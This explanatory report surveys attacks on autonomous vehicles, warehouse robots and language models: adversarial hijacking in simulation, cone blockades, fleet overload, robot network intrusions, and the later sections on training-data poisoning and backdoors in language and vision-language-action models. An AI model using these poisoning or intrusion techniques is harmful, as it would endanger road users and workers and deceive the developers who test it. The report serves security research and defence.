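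In the CARLA simulator, JackZebra attacked two driving programs, a version of TCP and the vision-language-action model SimLingo. With each program, it diverted the victim to the chosen place on 34 of 39 routes. Across both programs, it succeeded on 25 of 26 routes with one intersection, 23 of 26 with two and 20 of 26 with three. Those figures fit a 92% to 96% chance of success at each intersection, compounded over the route. Sun's group attributes most of the failures to circumstances such as simulator crashes, narrow roads and the timing of red lights.

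The hijacked car ran no red lights and braked hard less than half as often as it did on the same routes without interference. At two of five stop signs, it stopped behind the attacker but did not stop again at the line, as an impatient human driver might.

In the much more modest physical test, a small indoor car followed another that displayed pictures on a phone. Most of the time, the pictures changed the following car's steering in the intended direction, left or right, but there was no traffic and no set route for the car to leave.

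TCP resisted steering attacks in Wong's study but not in Sun's. The studies used different simulator versions and different attacks, so comparing them doesn't show why the results differed. A screen that stays in view and changes with the targeted car's behaviour is a stronger attack than a fixed patch, and the rule that protected TCP may have been looser or absent in Sun's version. A car with satellite positioning and a map has the data to detect its first wrong turn, and a robotaxi could then stop or alert its remote staff. Sun's group recommends comparing the car's movement over a longer period with maps, satellite positions and inertial sensors.

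End-to-end models seem to lose the protection of tracking objects over many frames, but developers can restore some of it with conventional code after the network. TCP's rule is a simple example, and Waymo's validation layer is a far more elaborate one. Separate modules don't guarantee protection either, since the modular car in Wang's simulation ran the stop sign in most runs once the attackers had allowed for its braking distance. None of these studies compares a modular and an end-to-end version of the same car, so the size of the loss is unknown.

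End-to-end models can also fail in a closed loop even when no image is altered. In *Driving in Corner Case* (2025), simulated cars around the victim made dangerous but physically plausible moves, and the models' scores and completion rates fell sharply.

### One success or an unbroken run

If a car remembers the signs it detects, a false sign has to fool it only once, just as someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot needs only one success in many tries. But a hiding attack against the same car has to work in every stretch of the approach.

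The contrast is less sharp for chatbots that act as agents. A planted instruction may have to remain effective through several steps of a task and then leave no trace in the agent's answer. A pattern on a stop sign has a new chance to work with every passing car. If it makes cars miss the sign on 5% of approaches, and the approaches are independent, there is about an even chance that at least one of the first 14 cars will run the sign. Most of those violations would still end without a collision, because the junction is often empty and the pattern doesn't hide crossing traffic from the car.

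These results support the view that physical attacks are harder, but mainly for attackers who want to hide something. Making a car stop is much easier. All three programs in Wong's study stopped for a patch, and a traffic cone can halt a robotaxi without any pattern. The car's advantage over the attacker is also smaller than the attacks' 28 failures in 30 suggest, because the attackers in that test had not designed their patterns around the car's braking distance or its memory.

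The T-shirt results support the view that physical attacks do greater harm. Failing to detect a pedestrian can lead directly to a collision, and the car can't find the pedestrian on a map instead. JackZebra offers one small piece of evidence on the third view, that robots increasingly share the weaknesses of chatbots. Its image-based attack diverted SimLingo, which is built on a vision-language model, as often as TCP, which uses a much smaller conventional network, so the language model made no measurable difference.

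## Cones, placed obstacles and network intrusion: attacks that need no adversarial input

In the autumn of 2026, a man in Denver repeatedly trapped Waymo cars with traffic cones. He would stop a robotaxi by pulling his car in front of it, then surround it with cones and throw eggs at it. According to the police report quoted in Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026), he placed the cones "to prevent the Waymo vehicle from moving". Waymo counted at least 30 egg attacks after it opened its Denver service in September and reported seven of them to the police.

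The cones were real, and nothing suggests that the cars misread the scene. Waymo's software treats cones as no-go zones, according to *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026). With no permitted path left, the planner kept the car where it was. Tangermann also writes that the cones obstruct the cameras, but that doesn't fit the police account, in which they stood around the car. Protesters in San Francisco had already disabled Waymo and Cruise cars with cones in 2023, and neither company answered when the local broadcaster KQED asked why this worked.

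The attacks in Denver did little damage, costing Waymo about $2,000 in total to take the cars out of service for cleaning. The attacker has also faced little legal risk. The cars film everything around them, but that did not deter him. Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* reports that police have photos and video of him and traced the Corolla to a company that leases cars to ride-hailing drivers, but had not identified him by early December. The district attorney's office said it didn't believe he had committed a crime, because there was no damage, though officials were still looking for a legal way to stop him.

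Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that a real attacker would use a bag rather than an adversarial pattern, and the Denver attacks fit that prediction. Such attacks are also hard to prevent in software, because a car that ignored cones would drive into roadworks.

### Planners that stop when they don't have to

A planner can also stop a car that has plenty of room, unlike the Denver cars, which had no way out. In *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022), Wan, Shen and colleagues looked for such cases with PlanFuzz, an automated testing tool that generates traffic scenes and adds objects that should not affect the car's decision, such as cardboard boxes beside the lane. It reports a fault when the planner gives up a manoeuvre it could safely complete. The group tested three planners from the open-source systems Apollo and Autoware and found nine faults. They called the result semantic denial of service,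 meaning that the car's computers keep running but the car no longer does its job.

These faults lay in the planning rules, so perfect perception would not have prevented them. A rule that keeps a wide margin around anything that might move into the lane makes a collision less likely, and a developer who mainly counts collisions may never notice that the margin is too wide. The versions the group tested are several years old, and the results don't show how Waymo's or Tesla's planners would behave.

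Ordinary objects can cause collisions as well as halts. *Exploring Adversarial Obstacle Attacks in Search-based Path Planning for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Szvoren, Liu and colleagues, 2025) summarizes an earlier study of robot motion planners in which attacks caused both. Some attacks made small changes to the surroundings that left the planner unable to find any valid path, with failure rates of up to 95%. Others placed an obstacle where the robot's sensors could not detect it, so the planner produced a path that ran into it, with collision rates of up to 90%.

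### A power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. The outage wasn't an attack on Waymo, but it shows how a whole fleet can stall at once. According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing to the state regulator, Waymo disclosed that 829 of its cars were operating in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes, or about two per car, which some coverage misreported as more than 1,500 stalled cars.

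Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car asks remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark lights on the day of the power cut. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* quotes Waymo's explanation that the power cut caused "a concentrated spike in these requests" and that the resulting backlog delayed its answers. The cars waited in the street in the meantime. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. Smith, a legal scholar, raised other possibilities, including a poor system for sorting the requests, but labelled them speculation, and nobody has confirmed them.

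A small excess of requests is enough to cause long waits. If cars send requests at a rate $\lambda$ and staff answer them at a lower rate $\mu$, the backlog after a time $t$ is $(\lambda-\mu)t$, and a new request waits about $(\lambda-\mu)t/\mu$. Suppose cars send nine requests a minute and staff can answer six. After 20 minutes, 60 cars are waiting and the newest will wait 10 minutes. If the rate then drops to four a minute, the staff still need half an hour to clear the backlog. Waiting cars can also block each other. Smith noticed robotaxis doing this in pictures from that evening, and pointed out that some may have to move before others can.

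By March 2026, Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The company said it had since updated the cars to handle dark traffic lights better and improved its staffing for large incidents, but it would not say how many people it had added.

An attacker could exploit the same weakness without cutting the power, because anything that makes many cars ask for help at once occupies the same staff. A prankster had 50 Waymos ordered onto one street with ordinary ride requests. One person with cones can stop only one or two cars at a time, so stopping a whole fleet would take many people or a disruption to something all the cars depend on.

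### When standing still does harm

A robotaxi that stops when it is in trouble can block people who need the road, although engineers generally treat stopping as the safe choice. During the power cut, a stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance on its way to a call by 40 minutes, according to SFMTA. Another blocked a fire unit on its way to a working fire. At the substation, firefighters had to move a Waymo before more units could get in. A stalled car also delayed a city transit vehicle by 41 minutes.

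Emergency dispatchers trying to get the cars moved called Waymo's hotline 31 times that afternoon and evening and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. Waymo told city officials that the surge in requests for help from its cars had also slowed its answers on the hotline, according to the county transport authority, SFCTA.

Waymo and the city describe the scale of the problem differently. A Waymo representative told the regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The fire department's dispatch records contain three such cases, which is consistent with that, but SFMTA thinks city staff recorded too few cases because they were busy with the emergency. Waymo said that 96% of the stoppages ended when the car drove on. It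 later counted 62 cars that its own crews or tow trucks had to retrieve and two that emergency workers moved. SFMTA found at least four incidents in which emergency workers moved cars. SFMTA also says it is hard to separate the effect of the stalled cars from that of the power cut, and did not report whether any patient was harmed.

A robotaxi can also block emergency vehicles when there is no power cut. KQED reports that a single Waymo blocked an ambulance responding to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, the day before San Francisco officials held a hearing on the December stoppages.

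Stopping on the road is more dangerous when the traffic behind is fast. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react and then brakes firmly needs about 37 metres to stop from 40 km/h, but about 134 metres from 105 km/h. On a freeway, a robotaxi that halts just beyond a bend or behind a lorry may leave the next driver too little room. There is little direct evidence of this. In two of the three fatal collisions involving Waymo cars that Westword lists, a human driver hit an empty Waymo from behind, but one Waymo was stopped in a traffic jam and the other was slowing to turn. A car with a human driver could have been hit in either situation. The freeway risk from Waymo is smaller for now because, according to the car news site InsideEVs, the company took its cars off US highways in November 2026 after a ban in California.

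A halted car also can't drive its passenger away from an attacker. The AI Incident Database records that in May 2026 vandals smashed a Waymo with a rider trapped inside. He reported a possible cut from the glass and said he had feared for his life. The eggs in Denver did no lasting damage, but the same cones would hold a car in place during a more violent attack.

### How an obstacle lengthens a robot's route

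In a warehouse, a blocked route rarely puts anyone in danger, but it costs time. Amazon uses the A* search algorithm to plan how to free a buried shelf. Many mobile robots use A* for a more familiar job, finding the way across a floor. The software divides the floor into small squares and keeps a cost map, in which free squares are cheap to cross, squares close to obstacles cost more, and occupied squares are impassable. Starting from the robot's position, A* repeatedly extends the most promising partial route. It ranks each square $n$ by

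$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n),$$

where $g(n)$ is the cost of getting there and $h(n)$ is an estimate of the cost still to come, such as the straight-line distance to the goal. As long as $h$ never overestimates, the first complete route that A* selects is the cheapest one.

A* contains no trained model and gives the right answer for whatever map it receives, so an attacker has to change the map or the floor. The effect depends on the layout. Suppose a robot has to travel the length of a 30-metre aisle with shelves on both sides, and the next aisle is 3 metres away. If the cost map shows a blockage before the robot sets off, it takes the next aisle and travels 36 metres. If it discovers the blockage only after 25 metres, it has to go back first and travels 86 metres in all. On an open floor, the same obstacle might add less than a metre. If obstacles close every route, A* finds no route and the robot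 waits.

Szvoren's group at University College London studied attacks that delay a robot without blocking it completely. They reasoned that a company would notice an immobile robot but might overlook a slow one. A competitor could use such delays to damage a company's reputation, or a thief could divert a delivery robot to a convenient place. The group allowed the attacker only one obstacle, which existed in the robot's cost map but not on the floor. Malicious software tried the obstacle at each point along the planned route, ran A* again each time, and kept the position that lengthened the route most.

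They tested the attack on a simulated wheeled robot that travelled from the centre of a warehouse to 23 destinations, making each trip three times with the attack and three times without. They then repeated the test on a real four-legged robot in three small layouts.

| Test | Average delay | Increase in travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated warehouse | 17.8 seconds | 36% |
| Real robot, tunnel | 10.1 seconds | 86% |
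| Real robot, T-wall | 1.6 seconds | 10% |
| Real robot, turn | 0.2 seconds | 2% |

The search ran while the robot was already moving, so the obstacle was sometimes placed too late. The group reports a success rate of 91.3% in the simulation and 100% on the real robot, but the second figure counts the turn as a success, although the robot lost almost no time there. The delays are more informative than the success rates. The paper's abstract calls them "even more pronounced" on the real robot, but that is true only of the tunnel. The average increase across the three layouts was 32%, slightly less than in the simulation.

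The attacker in this study needed the map, the robot's destination, and either malicious software on the robot or control of its messages. Somebody with that much access could usually do worse than delay the robot by 18 seconds, so the attack makes sense only if staying hidden matters more than the size of the effect. A robot whose laser scanner detects empty floor where the map shows an obstacle could also correct the map. Placing a real box in a narrow aisle requires no access to the software, and the robot can't remove the box by correcting its map, but the next worker to pass will probably pick it up.

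### From one slow robot to a crowded floor

A delay to one robot matters little by itself. If a fleet has $N$ robots and an average job takes time $T$, the fleet completes $N/T$ jobs per unit of time. Making every job 36% longer would therefore cut output by about 26%, but slowing one robot in a hundred by the same amount would cut it by less than 0.3%. An attacker who can slow only a few robots has to rely on them holding up others.

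Suppose a robot enters a busy travel lane every four seconds, and the lane can handle at most one every three seconds. If one robot stops for a minute, 15 others queue behind it. Once it moves, the queue shrinks by only one robot every 12 seconds because new ones keep arriving, so the lane needs another three minutes to recover. In a lane closer to its limit, recovery takes much longer. If the queue reaches back to a crossing, it also blocks robots that don't need that lane.

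Rerouting moves the problem elsewhere. Amazon's planner plans one shelf extraction at a time, as Tokekar and colleagues explain, so the plan it scores best can still crowd the travel lanes minutes later. This delay makes it hard to tell which decision caused a slowdown, and would presumably make a deliberate disturbance hard to trace too.

The same work suggests that a fleet can partly adapt. In one simulation, half of the picking stations logged off mid-shift, and software that kept adjusting the planner's settings then achieved 14.3% more throughput than fixed settings did. But that change was lasting and not concealed, and the software corrects itself using measured throughput. Neither Szvoren's group nor Tokekar's tested an attack on a whole fleet, so the size of such an attack's effect is unknown.

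### Intruders on the network

An attacker who can send a robot commands does not need an adversarial input. MIT's *Key Vulnerabilities in the Warehouses of The Future*, based on previous research and the views of more than 40 specialists, points out that companies increasingly rent robots from suppliers who keep remote access to them, and that each additional supplier and connected system gives attackers another possible way into the network. High staff turnover adds to the problem, and physical access to the building remains a primary weakness.

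Security researchers have found serious flaws in the MiR100, a transport robot made by Mobile Industrial Robots that many companies use as a base for other robots. The *Robot Hacking Manual (RHM)* (2022) lists one, with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, that let an intruder disable the safety features. It affected older versions of the robot's software and was shared by several sister models. Another flaw exposed the robot's internal messages to every network it was connected to, including poorly secured wireless ones.

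*Cybersecurity in Robotics* (2021) describes an attack of this kind on an unnamed industrial transport robot. The robot's safety scanners send signals to a safety controller, a small separate computer that cuts the motor power. Because of basic lapses, such as unchanged default passwords, an intruder could replace the controller's program so that neither the scanners nor the emergency stop would stop the robot. The manufacturer has since fixed the flaw.

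A printed pattern can't deceive the safety scanner, but this robot's safety controller was on the same network as everything else, so an intruder could reach it without attacking a model.

Software updates alone do not make a robot secure. *CAI* (2025) demonstrates an AI system for security testing on a MiR100 with newer software. The system found known flaws and signs that an attacker had disabled the robot's protective stop zones. Because this was a demonstration of a tool, it is weak evidence of how often such tampering happens in working warehouses. In *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) partly blames manufacturers for the general state of robot security, arguing that they take little responsibility for it and leave the burden to their customers.

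Humanoid robots, which companies are beginning to try out in logistics, have similar problems. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found that an attacker within Bluetooth range could take full control of the G1, a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree. The secret keys that should have prevented this were identical in every G1 and in several other Unitree models, the kind of shared flaw Schneier warned about, so anyone who extracted them from one robot could use them on all the rest.

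The G1 also sent status reports to remote servers every five minutes without notifying its operator. The reports the researchers captured contained battery levels, joint temperatures and similar data. The robot's microphone and camera streams could be used for spying, but the researchers could not confirm that it sent them out. An AI agent they ran on the robot mapped the manufacturer's online systems and prepared attacks on them, but did not carry them out. Mayoral-Vilches works for a company that sells robot security, so he has an interest in the subject, but the paper rates the G1's security design as the most mature its authors had seen in a commercial robot.

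### Roads and warehouses compared

A robotaxi can do far more damage in a collision than a warehouse robot. The energy of a moving object is $\tfrac12 mv^2$, so a two-tonne car at 40 km/h carries about 123,000 joules, roughly 220 times the 560 joules of a warehouse robot that weighs 500 kilograms with its load and moves at 1.5 metres per second. This comparison understates the robot's danger in a narrow space, because a slow, heavy machine can still crush a person against a shelf if its motors keep pushing. The protective stop exists mainly to prevent this, so an intruder who disables it puts people at risk of injury as well as causing delay.

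Robotaxis and warehouse robots also put different people at risk. A robotaxi shares the road with children, cyclists and drivers who have had no training and never agreed to its presence. Warehouse workers are fewer and usually trained, and a manager can clear the floor when something goes wrong, but they may spend a whole shift close to the machines. MIT's specialists named the size of the newer mobile equipment and its closeness to staff as a safety problem.

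Warehouse robots are under stronger central control than robotaxis. An intruder in the fleet manager could stop or misdirect hundreds of robots within minutes. The likely result is a day of lost orders, which mostly inconveniences the owner. Robotaxis plan their own movements, so an intruder at the company's remote-assistance desk could not simply steer them. But the San Francisco power cut showed that they can still share a bottleneck, and when they stop, they do so on streets that ambulances need.

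### Overload and stolen accounts

Attackers can also target language-model services without an adversarial prompt. In a denial-of-service attack, they send so many requests, or such demanding ones, that other users get no answer. With a stolen password, they can read a user's conversations, run up charges, or use whatever email and files the account's agent can reach. These attacks are older than language models and work against almost any online service.

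A remote-assistance desk can be overloaded just as a chatbot can, but recovery takes more work. A chatbot company can limit each account's requests, add servers, and resume service as soon as the flood ends, whereas Waymo had to send crews to collect 62 cars. Waymo also can't block a man with a cone the way a chatbot company can block an account. But an attacker on the street reaches far fewer targets. The Denver man carried out about 30 attacks in about two months, while one successful flood can cut off millions of chatbot users at once.

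Stolen access is more dangerous on a robot than on a chatbot because it can lead directly to movement, and an intruder who also reaches the safety controller can remove the last protection against injury. It can also spread further. Chatbot accounts usually have separate passwords, so stealing one doesn't open the others, but Unitree's robots shared keys, so a key taken from one robot could be used on others.

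These simple attacks support part of the case that physical attacks are harder. Adversarial patterns are difficult to make, and the people who have actually disrupted robotaxis used cones and ride requests. But that difficulty protects a robotaxi very little if a cone can stop it. The attacks give more support to the view that physical attacks do greater harm, because a halted car can delay an ambulance and an intruder can disable a robot's emergency stop, neither of which has an equivalent in a chat window. That support is limited because the worst documented delays came from a power cut and the MiR100 findings came from researchers. These cases give little support to the third view, that robots are coming to share the weaknesses of chatbots, since default passwords, shared keys and overloaded help desks would be just as dangerous in a robot with no language model.

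## Poisoned training data in robots and in language models

An intruder with a stolen key has to be connected to a robot to misuse it, but someone who poisons its training data may have left months before the robot misbehaves. The company itself trains, tests and installs the model containing the harmful behaviour, and may notice nothing because a backdoor stays inactive until its trigger appears.

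### How a model learns a backdoor

Suppose a company trains a robot arm on 500 recorded demonstrations, each of which pairs camera images and an instruction with the movements that carry it out. An attacker replaces five of them with demonstrations in which a certain cup stands on the table and the arm picks it up, regardless of the instruction. Training then adjusts the model $f$ in small steps to reduce its total error,

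$$\sum_{\text{clean}} L\big(f(x),\,y\big) \;+\; \sum_{\text{poisoned}} L\big(f(x_\tau),\,y^*\big).$$

Here $y$ is the right movement for an ordinary scene $x$, $x_\tau$ is a scene that contains the trigger (the cup), and $y^*$ is the movement the attacker wants. Once the model can do the ordinary tasks, much of its remaining error comes from the five poisoned demonstrations, which all train it to reach for the cup. The other 495 contain no cup, so none of them shows the right movement when the cup is present. The model reduces both sums by working normally when there is no cup and reaching for the cup when there is one. The company won't discover this in testing unless somebody happens to put the cup on the table.

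*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave the first systematic account of backdoors in neural networks, according to *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (Syeda and Elmahallawy, 2026). *BadNets* showed that an image classifier could learn to misclassify any picture containing a small pattern of pixels while still classifying other pictures normally.

### Why the number of poisoned documents matters

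Experiments in 2025 suggested that the success of a poisoning attack on a language model depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training data. Researchers usually describe an attack by that percentage, and for a large model even a small percentage is more text than an attacker could realistically plant. The experiments trained models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). About 250 poisoned documents compromised models of every size to a similar degree, even though the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. If each document were 1,000 tokens long, 250 of them would make up about a millionth of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest models. *!Imperio, smolVLA* (Bühler and Schutera, 2026) cites this result as a reason to take the poisoning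 of robot data seriously.

Adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a small open language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. They then fine-tuned (further trained) a fresh copy of the model on these lists, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the copy answered in German to 72% of questions that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. The extra training time doesn't explain this, because training for equally long on the poisoned lists alone had no effect. Even with 20 times as many poisoned lists, the rate reached at most 4%.

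Clarke's group explains the effect with a simple regression model. In the poisoned lists, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael) always occur together, so the data doesn't show which one goes with German. Suppose the model's tendency to use German is the sum of $3w_1$ if it is continuing a list and $w_2$ if the prompt mentions Michael. The 3 makes the task the more prominent feature. The poisoned lists require $3w_1 + w_2 = 1$. Training favours small weights, and the smallest that fit are $w_1 = 0.3$ and $w_2 = 0.1$, so the tendency is only 0.1 when a different kind of question mentions Michael. Adding the clean lists also requires $3w_1 = 0$, which leaves $w_2 = 1$, so the name alone is enough to make the model use German.

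The effect also occurred in a classifier for handwritten digits, where 500 poisoned images made the trigger work on 9.8% of test images, and adding 9,000 correctly labelled images raised this to 60.5%. The clean data has to resemble the poison. Unrelated clean data did not create a backdoor, and it weakened an existing one. A company that checks data in batches could therefore train a test model on a suspicious batch, find nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by mixing the batch with its own clean data.

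### Four backdoors in robot arms

Poisoned robot datasets usually have the mixture that Clarke's group describes, with a few poisoned episodes among many clean ones of the same task. Bühler and Schutera fine-tuned smolVLA, a small open vision-language-action model (VLA), to place a Lego brick on a square with a low-cost arm. The poisoned episodes paired a made-up word in the instruction with a single fixed pose. After training on 320 clean episodes and three poisoned ones, the arm failed in all 90 trials in which the instruction contained the word, holding the fixed pose instead of placing the brick. With one poisoned episode, it succeeded in 6.7% of such trials. But the word also lowered an unpoisoned model's success rate from about 50% to 27.8%, so the poison caused only part of the drop.

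*State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly unusual starting position of the robot arm as its trigger, rather than a word or object. A maintenance technician could set this position. The attack didn't require knowing which model the victim would train, and it made five models fail at five real-world tasks in 89.5% to 98.3% of trials. These figures include failures that would have happened anyway. Before poisoning, the model with the 98.3% rate had failed about a fifth of ordinary trials at the same task, and the main results don't include a failure rate for an unpoisoned model started from the unusual position. On the longest simulated tasks, the reported attack success rate for two of the models was lower than their ordinary failure rate.

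It is harder to make an arm carry out a whole task of the attacker's choice. In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) attempted this with a word and an object as a combined trigger. They also tested an older attack that makes the gripper open. On one type of model, the older attack worked in 94% of simulated trials, with a red dot added to the camera image as the trigger. On a real arm running the same type of model, with a blue cube as the trigger, it worked in only 20% of trials. The change of trigger may explain part of the gap, but simulated success rates can be a poor guide to results with real objects.

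Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, also redirected the arm to a chosen task, using much less poisoned data. Their attack averaged a 78.2% success rate in simulation, compared with 15.5% for the strongest earlier attack at the same 1% poisoning rate. However, their attacker also controls the fine-tuning and can adjust the trigger object to suit the model. The result is therefore better evidence of the risk from a dishonest model supplier than from a stranger who slips five episodes into a dataset. With an unadjusted object, success on one set of tasks fell from 86.4% to 20.4%.

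| Study | Trigger | Poisoned demonstrations | What counts as success | Simulation | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bühler and Schutera | Word | 3 with 320 clean (0.9%) | The task fails | Not tested | 100% |
| Guo and colleagues | Starting position | 10 of 100 (10%) | The task fails | 43–90% | 89.5–98.3% |
| Li and colleagues | Word and object | 4% | The arm completes the attacker's task | 58.4% | 50% |
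| Huang and colleagues | Object | 5 of 500 in simulation, 2 with 200 clean on the real arm (1%) | The arm completes the attacker's task | 78.2% | 57.5% |

Some of these attacks take less work than the percentages suggest. One per cent of 500 demonstrations is five, and Guo's 10% is only ten demonstrations. Bühler and Schutera made their three poisoned episodes, which last 45 seconds in total, by altering existing recordings, so they needed no robot time. LeRobot, an open platform for sharing robot data, had a community collection of about 22,900 episodes, so 1% of it would be about 230. If the number of poisoned episodes matters rather than their share, as with the 250 documents, far fewer might be enough.

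Bühler and Schutera leave that question open, and the other evidence is mixed. Clarke's results suggest that extra clean episodes of the same task could strengthen a robot's backdoor. But Huang's group found that, in ordinary training, the adjustments from clean and poisoned demonstrations conflicted 68% of the time. Li's group found that training for too long weakened the backdoor. When Syeda and Elmahallawy reproduced two published attacks at the 2% rate their inventors had used, neither worked reliably.

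### Riders who vanish and cars that swerve

Some driving systems use a world model, which predicts how the scene ahead will develop, and plan the car's path from its predictions. In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) poisoned the world model of an open research system that uses a front camera. They inserted a delivery rider in a yellow helmet into four consecutive video frames and left the next four unaltered, without the rider. From such clips, the model learned to predict that the rider would disappear. The network that plans the path was trained only on clean data.

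With 5% of the clips poisoned, the world model erased the rider in 92.5% of test clips. In 86.2%, it erased the rider and the planner also kept the car going when it should have slowed or yielded. An unpoisoned system made both errors in 12.5% of clips. The trigger was not very precise, since a rider in blue set off both errors in 24.6% of clips and a yellow bicycle in 31.4%. The poisoned 5% amounted to about 1,700 clips in each pass through the training data, over 300 times as many items as Huang's five demonstrations. All the tests ran in open loop, on recorded clips. A car with a separate lidar-based collision check might still have braked for the rider.

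Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, used the movements of other cars as the trigger. Their driving models learned by offline reinforcement learning, which uses a fixed set of recorded drives in which every action has a score. The attacker changed both the actions and the scores. When two cars overtook the simulated car at the same moment, it suddenly turned left. At a 10% poisoning rate, it failed to reach its destination in every test drive with the trigger, on easy, medium and hard roads. Without the trigger, it failed in 0% of drives on easy roads, 15% on medium roads and 33% on hard roads. A more complicated trigger worked in only 56% of drives on the hard roads.

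Chen's group also tested rates of up to 40%, which strengthened the backdoor but made ordinary driving worse. At first, the poisoned car also swerved when only one other car overtook it. The group therefore added an equal number of counterexamples, which were drives with similar manoeuvres and normal reactions. This cut false alarms from 78–100% of drives to 13% or less. The counterexamples serve the same purpose as Clarke's clean lists, but the attacker has to supply them, so the attacker's real share of the data is roughly double the stated 10%. The simulator also gave the models a tidy summary of the surroundings instead of raw sensor data, which made the trigger easier to recognize than it would be on a road.

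If a driving model accepts language, a backdoor trigger can be partly verbal. In *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) combined graffiti on a building with an instruction in a different language from most of the training data. They report 90% success at a 10% poisoning rate, with no false activations on the larger of their two models. The poisoned model scored better than the clean one on most ordinary measures, so a company watching for a drop in quality would have missed the attack. Success means the model produced the attacker's chosen output, and no car acted on it.

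### Who can write to the training data

Anyone can write 250 documents and publish them on the open web with little effort or expense. The attacker can't be sure that a language-model company will collect them or that they will pass its filters.

Shared robot datasets are open to contributors in much the same way. LeRobot's community collection consisted of 481 datasets from many people, and Bühler and Schutera point out that nothing guarantees that these contributors are honest. Such collections are tiny compared with the web, so an attacker can supply a noticeable share of the data in one.

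A supplier of pretrained models has more power than any contributor, because it also controls the training. Huang's attacker is in this position. When the group trained the model further on clean demonstrations, as a buyer might, most of the backdoor survived. A hidden trait can also pass from one model to another through training data that shows no sign of it, as the German habit did in Clarke's number lists. That route seems to require both models to start from the same weights, so it would not normally apply to the small "student" models that Waymo trains to copy its large ones. A student could still learn a backdoor, however, by copying how the large model behaves when the trigger is present.

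A robotaxi company's own driving logs are the hardest of these sources to reach. Someone who stages a scene for a passing Waymo controls what its cameras record, but not how the car drives or how the company labels the scene. All three driving attacks above needed more control than that. Shuai's group edited video frames, Chen's rewrote actions and scores, and Wang's changed the model's expected answers. A staged scene is therefore much weaker than these results might suggest. However, companies look for unusual events to train on, which could make a staged scene more likely to be selected.

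An attacker could more plausibly poison the data through an employee or contractor. Chen's group assumes that the attacker works for an outside labelling firm, and notes that Scale AI is credited with the labels in nuScenes, a widely used public driving dataset. Waymo does much of its labelling with software, so fewer people can tamper with the labels. But compromised labelling software could repeat the same error across millions of scenes.

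Warehouse operators often depend on their robot supplier's data and models, and they let technicians handle the machines. Guo's attack requires access to the supplier's data or models to plant the backdoor, and physical access to the robot to set the starting position that activates it.

### From a word to a sequence of movements

A trigger object, such as a printed pattern, has to work from different angles and in different light, which a trigger word does not. Words also worked better than objects on VLAs in Li's simulated tests. A word alone made the arm complete the attacker's task in 66.7% of trials, an object alone in 46.2%, and both together in 58.4%, so adding the object to the word weakened the attack. Guo's group chose the arm's starting position as the trigger because an arm measures its own joints far more consistently than a camera records an object. In their tests on a real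 arm, two older attacks with visible triggers succeeded in only 36% to 76% of trials.

A trigger word works only if somebody can get it into the robot's instructions. Anyone who can reach the table can place a trigger object on it, and two drivers could overtake a robotaxi together on a public road without looking suspicious.

The poisoned labels also differ, being text in a language model and a series of movements in a VLA. The trigger in a VLA therefore causes motion directly, with no written answer for a filter to check.

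The robot has to keep making those movements for several seconds, and each one changes the camera images. Huang's group divided the attacker's task into five stages: approaching the object, grasping it, lifting it, releasing it and leaving it stable in the right place. With the older attacks, the simulated arm nearly always approached the trigger object but often failed later. With one of them, half of all trials failed between lifting and releasing. On the real arm, Huang's own attack disrupted the original task in 72 of 80 trials but completed the attacker's task in only 46. If the five stages were independent and equally difficult, that 57.5% success rate would mean about 90% success at each stage, since $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. An attacker who only wants the robot to fail doesn't need to complete all five stages, and failure may be harmful enough if the robot is carrying something fragile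 or working near people.

### Finding the poison and removing the backdoor

Robot data is much easier to inspect than web text. At 30 frames a second, LeRobot's community collection amounts to about 100 hours of video, which a small team could watch in a week. Reading 260 billion tokens at 250 words a minute would take about 1,500 years nonstop. Inspection would probably catch several of the published attacks. Bühler and Schutera's poisoned episodes show a still picture throughout. In Huang's, the arm visibly does something other than what it was asked to do. Guo's recorded commands should no longer match the arm's movement in the video, and software that tracks objects from frame to frame could detect that Shuai's rider vanishes. None of these studies tested such checks, and an attacker who expected them would hide the poison better.

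Bühler and Schutera want developers to treat the provenance of data, meaning where it came from and who has changed it, as a central safety concern. They did not test a provenance check. A digital signature can prove that a file is unchanged since its contributor signed it. It would not stop a contributor from poisoning the data before signing, but it would identify that contributor, so developers who discovered the problem could remove the contributor's other data too.

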